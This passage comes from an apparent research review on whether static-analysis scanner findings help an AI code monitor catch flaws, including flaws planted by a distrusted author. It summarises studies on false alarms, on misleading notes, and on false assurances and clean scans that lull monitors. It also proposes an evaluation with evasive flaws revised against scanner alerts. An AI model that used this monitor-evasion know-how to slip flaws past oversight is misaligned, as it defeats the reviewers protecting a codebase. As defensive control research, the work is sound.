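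Iranmanesh and colleagues compared this package with a simpler prompt that contained the alert and a few lines of code around each step. They tested ten models on 58 CodeQL alerts from seven open-source Java projects. The package raised the F1 scores of nine models. F1 combines two measures of accuracy and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.62 to 0.37, so a project should test the package with its own monitor. The experiment added the full path, the rules and the checklist together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

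A third option is to pass on only a number or a verdict. A number can reflect how reliable a rule has been in the project's own tests, and it leaves out wording that might distract the model, but the model can't check it against the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes an experiment that added labels saying an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. Most models' verdicts shifted toward the label, while precision stayed between 49% and 55%. The labels were unrelated to the truth, so they couldn't have raised precision. The useful finding is that models tend to follow a verdict they can't check. If a project uses a number, combining it with the monitor's score outside the model seems safer.

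### Letting the monitor request scans

A monitor that can run scans itself can investigate code it has flagged as suspicious, for example by checking whether data from a web request can reach a function that looks risky, but it has to flag the code first.

*VULNSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that uses a model to judge scanner alerts on C and C++ code. Program analysis first collects the code connected to the reported line, and the model can then request more in up to ten rounds. When the researchers removed the initial code and left only the requests, accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on 48 alerts from libtiff, an image library, and from 93% to 78% on 27 alerts from other projects.

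Unlimited tool access can also hurt performance. According to *Less Is More* (2026), QLCoder's developers found that their agent did worse when it could compile and run queries freely, because it overused the tool. That agent was writing CodeQL queries, not reviewing code, so this is only weak evidence about monitors.

Scans that the monitor chooses are also harder to repeat, since two reviews of the same change may use different scans. A project could avoid most of these problems by always running a standard scan and then letting the monitor request a limited number of extra ones.

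### Before or after the monitor's own judgment

If the monitor gets the scanner's findings from the start, it can use them to decide where to look, which is useful in a large change. But its suspicion score will then reflect those findings, and a project that adds them again will count the same evidence twice. Asking for a score before giving the monitor any findings produces one that doesn't depend on them. The project can then combine the score and the findings with a formula, or give the monitor the findings and ask for a revised score.

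In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tried the second approach with a DeepSeek model. The model first judged C and C++ functions without help, then received notes from a static analyzer and could change its verdict. Its accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than when it received the same accurate notes from the start. However, the researchers compared several methods on a development set and didn't retest this one on new code, so part of the gain may be luck.

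The simplest formula flags a change if either the monitor or the scanner flags it. Whether this helps depends on the false alarms. Suppose a project can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless changes. The monitor alone finds 64% of flaws at that rate, or 60% if it flags only 4% of harmless changes. The project could use the remaining 1% for the scanner's alerts. The combination beats the monitor alone only if the scanner reports more than 10% of the flaws that the monitor misses (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64).

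A scanner may well pass that test on accidental flaws, but its recall on evasive ones could be close to zero, in which case the combination would find 60% of them instead of 64%. A project should therefore measure the scanner's recall on the flaws that the monitor missed, as it would for a second scanner.

### Gains from removing false alarms

ZeroFalse only judges alerts that CodeQL has already raised, so all of its benefit comes from removing false ones. Its published measures need some care. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a dismissed false alarm as a success, so their "recall" is the share of false alarms that the model dismissed, and their "precision" is the share of dismissals that were right. Converted into counts, the results on the 58 alerts from real projects include these:

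| Model | False alarms dismissed (of 35) | Correct alerts dismissed (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

With GPT-5, the share of correct alerts rose from 40% (23 of 58) to 88% (23 of 26). But 29 of the 35 false alarms came from two projects that had no correct alerts, so the test contains less variety than its size suggests. The researchers also labeled alerts by comparing them with the fix for one known vulnerability per project, so an alert about a different real flaw would count as false.

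#### Checking the model's premises

VulnSAGE also removes false alarms, but it first checks facts behind the model's reasoning. Suppose a scanner warns that a program may read a variable before setting it, and the model's explanation is that a helper function sets the variable first. Program analysis can't fully determine what the helper does, but it can check whether the program passes the variable to it. VulnSAGE requires the model to cite such facts and accepts its explanation only if all of them hold. If the check fails, the model can correct its citations once. If no explanation passes, VulnSAGE records the alert as uncertain.

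Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.5 on 187 labeled alerts. It rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Without the check on premises, it accepted 14 of the libtiff false alarms instead of four, and in the smaller set it rejected three real defects instead of one. Even with the check, a model can cite correct facts and still misjudge, for example, whether a block of memory is large enough.

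The researchers then ran five scanners, including CodeQL and Semgrep, on the 200 C and C++ projects with the most stars on GitHub:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the five scanners | 45,440 |
| Alerts that VulnSAGE judged correct | 1,040 |
| Separate defects after merging duplicates | 486 |
| Defects in programs that could run in the test environment | 154 |
| Defects reproduced at run time | 104 |

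Maintainers had responded to 26 of the 104 reports and confirmed 24 defects, ten of which were new to them. This is strong evidence that a model can find real defects among a very large number of alerts. However, a scanner had raised an alert on each of those ten defects, and the results don't show how many real defects were among the 44,400 alerts that VulnSAGE rejected or left uncertain.

#### How much a filter helps with planted flaws

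In the earlier example of 10,000 changes with 10 planted flaws, a scanner with 29% recall flagged an average of 2.9 planted flaws and 499.5 harmless changes. A filter with VulnSAGE's rates on the labeled alerts would keep about 2.7 of those planted flaws and 41 of the harmless changes, raising the chance that an alert points to a planted flaw from 0.6% to about 6%.

Reviewers with time for 100 changes could then read every remaining alert and catch about 2.7 planted flaws, compared with 0.58 without the filter. But 7.1 of the 10 planted flaws had clean scans, so they never reach the filter. If evasion cut the scanner's recall to 3%, even a perfect filter would pass only 0.3 of the 10 flaws to reviewers.

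### Gains from finding more flaws

In the IRIS system, by contrast, a language model helps before the scan. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, describe four steps:

1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a Java project calls, and the project's own functions that other programs might call.
2. The model labels those that could be sources or sinks for a given type of flaw.
3. CodeQL tracks taint using the model's labels.
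4. The model reads the code along each reported path and dismisses the alerts it considers false.

On 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. To see where the gain came from, Li and colleagues replaced the labels one set at a time:

| Sources | Sinks | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's | CodeQL's | 27 |
| GPT-4's | CodeQL's | 36 |
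| CodeQL's | GPT-4's | 24 |
| GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 55 |

The extra detections therefore came from the labels in the second step, and most of these detections needed both sets. For example, one library function builds an error message and can run code contained in the message. CodeQL did not list this function as a sink, but the model identified it as dangerous.

The filter in the fourth step can only remove alerts. It improved precision with the three stronger models, including GPT-4, but lowered it with the smaller ones. Even with GPT-4, an average of 85% of the reported paths didn't match the known vulnerability, compared with 90% for CodeQL alone. Some of those paths may lead to other real flaws, since Li and colleagues judged that 27 of 50 randomly chosen alerts pointed to code potentially open to attack.

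These flaws were accidental, and the gain may not carry over to flaws written to evade detection. IRIS adds sources and sinks, but most of the changes that hid flaws from CodeQL in Cao and colleagues' test exploited gaps in how CodeQL models the flow of data through library functions. The published version of IRIS doesn't use the language model's labels for that flow, so it probably wouldn't have restored most of the lost alerts. A language model could label that flow too, which seems worth testing.

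IRIS also inherits the limits of taint tracking. *ARQ* (2026) points out that most types of C and C++ vulnerability require reasoning about pointers and memory lifetimes, which taint tracking doesn't provide. *vEcho* (2026) objects that IRIS stops once it has checked the paths CodeQL reported, so the model never searches for flaws beyond them.

*LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) reports results on 25 open-source projects. Semgrep alone raised 125 correct alerts and 225 false ones. Adding a small language model fine-tuned for the task increased the correct findings to 170 and reduced the false ones to 20.

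The number of additional flaws should be read with caution. Agrawal and Ahi report 100% recall because their list of known vulnerabilities also has 170 entries, but a quarter of a million lines of code could easily contain flaws that aren't on the list. Some of the new findings also began with an alert. In one case, Semgrep had flagged a user-controlled file path, and the model followed it into another file to confirm the flaw. A monitor wouldn't have had that alert to start from if the scan had found nothing.

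### The case for using scanners as an input

A scanner with fixed rules and settings normally raises the same alerts each time it scans the same code. This lets a project measure the scanner's recall and notice when an alert disappears. Models are less consistent, as the WordPress test showed.

Scanning is also fast enough to cover a whole project. The full IRIS analysis, using a small model, took about a minute on many of the Java projects and 38 minutes on one with 7.7 million lines of code, although a few took several hours.

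Persuasive comments in code can sway a reviewing model but not a scanner that traces data flow, because the scanner ignores all comments except those that suppress its findings.

Accurate scanner findings may not improve a monitor's judgment much. Liu and Gao measured the effect on 187 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Their analyzer's notes listed the risky operations in a function, the checks that protected them and any remaining concerns. Accurate notes changed the accuracy of two DeepSeek models by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Notes limited to the operations the repair affected raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but this could also be chance.

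The analyzer had little opportunity to help in this test because each function had at most 150 lines and the model could read the whole function. A scanner that follows data across many files might give a monitor information it would otherwise lack.

### How findings can mislead a monitor

Liu and Gao also gave models false notes. For vulnerable functions, they made up an assurance that the missing check was present. For repaired functions, they made up an alarm that the new check was missing. They compared each false note with accurate notes about the same operations. One DeepSeek model gave these results:

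| | Correct verdicts with accurate notes | Correct verdicts with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired functions, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

The false assurance made the model miss more vulnerabilities, whereas the false alarm improved its verdicts. When told in a note that a check was missing, the model usually looked for the check and found it, but when told that a check was present, it often accepted this and looked no further. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

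The model could spot most of the false assurances when the researchers asked it to check each claim separately. It rejected 76% of them, about the same share as for false alarms.

The researchers then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points, while false alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any. False assurances have little effect on models that call almost everything vulnerable.

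#### Wrong reassurance from a clean scan

A clean scan may mislead less than a false claim that a certain line contains a check, because it is vaguer. But one result suggests that missing warnings can mislead too. When Liu and Gao deleted the assurances and left a list of operations with no concerns beside them, the model detected no more of the vulnerabilities than it had with the assurances.

Warnings in the prompt do not reliably fix the problem. Presenting the assurances as unverified claims raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

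It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the monitor which claims the code contradicts. On new functions, this raised DeepSeek's detection rate from 54% to 66% when false assurances were present. A second model improved by 6 points, which could be chance.

This remedy needs a specific claim to check, and a clean scan doesn't contain one. A project could instead leave clean scans out of the prompt, or tell the monitor only which files and types of flaw the scan covered. If the project combines scores outside the model, it can give a clean scan the small weight its likelihood ratio justifies.

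#### Distraction and discarded alerts

Alerts may also draw a monitor's attention away from a planted flaw elsewhere in the change, though the evidence is mixed. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, a DeepSeek model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes. When the notes became a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. In the main experiment, however, correct warnings about unrelated operations did not affect accuracy. Those functions were short, and a monitor that receives 40 alerts on a large change might react differently.

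A monitor that filters alerts can discard the only alert that points to the planted flaw. In the ZeroFalse test, gpt-oss-20b dismissed five of the 23 correct alerts. VulnSAGE rejected four of 90 real defects and left one uncertain. When Liu and Gao asked their DeepSeek model to check accurate concerns one at a time, it rejected 45% of them.

Losing a few correct alerts may be acceptable when the goal is to fix as many mistakes as possible, but it is more serious when a single planted flaw could give an attacker control of the system. A project that distrusts the code's author should therefore use the monitor's verdicts to decide which alerts people read first, without deleting the rest. It should also keep uncertain alerts separate from rejected ones and have someone read a random sample of the rejections.

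### An experiment with and without scanner findings

Liu and Gao's experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether scanner findings help a trusted monitor. But it used accidental flaws, notes from an analyzer they had built for the purpose, and models that gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of suspicion scores. The tests of ZeroFalse, VulnSAGE and IRIS measured how well each system judged alerts or found vulnerabilities, but didn't compare a monitor's detection of planted flaws with and without a scanner.

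A direct comparison would give one monitor the same code under five conditions:

| Condition | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|
| Code only | The change and the surrounding code |
| Code only, more effort | The same code, with extra reasoning equal to what the findings would take |
| Real findings | The code with each alert and its path, or a notice that the scan was clean |
| Misleading clean scan | The code with a notice that the scan was clean, even if it raised alerts |
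| Separate scores | The code only, with a formula that adds the scanner's result afterward |

The second condition is necessary because a monitor that reads findings also does more work, and the extra work alone might explain an improvement.

The code should include harmless changes, accidental flaws and evasive flaws, all from similar projects and tasks. The people or models who write the evasive flaws should see the scanner's alerts and be able to revise their drafts. Someone else should then confirm that every flaw still works. About 1,000 harmless changes would be enough to estimate a false alarm rate near 5%. If two conditions gave different results on 20% of the flaws, about 155 flaws of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in recall.

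The comparison also needs a fixed false alarm rate. Without notes, one of Liu and Gao's models flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions, but also 64% of the repaired ones. The researchers should set the suspicion threshold for each condition so that the monitor flags 5% of harmless changes, and then compare recall.

The misleading condition should be an exception and use the threshold from the real-findings condition, because a project wouldn't know that a clean scan was misleading and so couldn't adjust the threshold for it.

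Evaluations should report results separately for accidental and evasive flaws, and for cases where the scanner flagged the planted flaw, flagged only something else, or raised no alert. A drop in recall when the scanner flagged only something else would suggest distraction, and a drop when it raised no alert would suggest false reassurance.

Scanner findings seem most likely to help the monitor catch somewhat more accidental flaws, but to make no difference or slightly reduce its detection of evasive ones. If so, maintainers who distrust the code's author could show the monitor the scanner's alerts but not tell it when a scan finds nothing.
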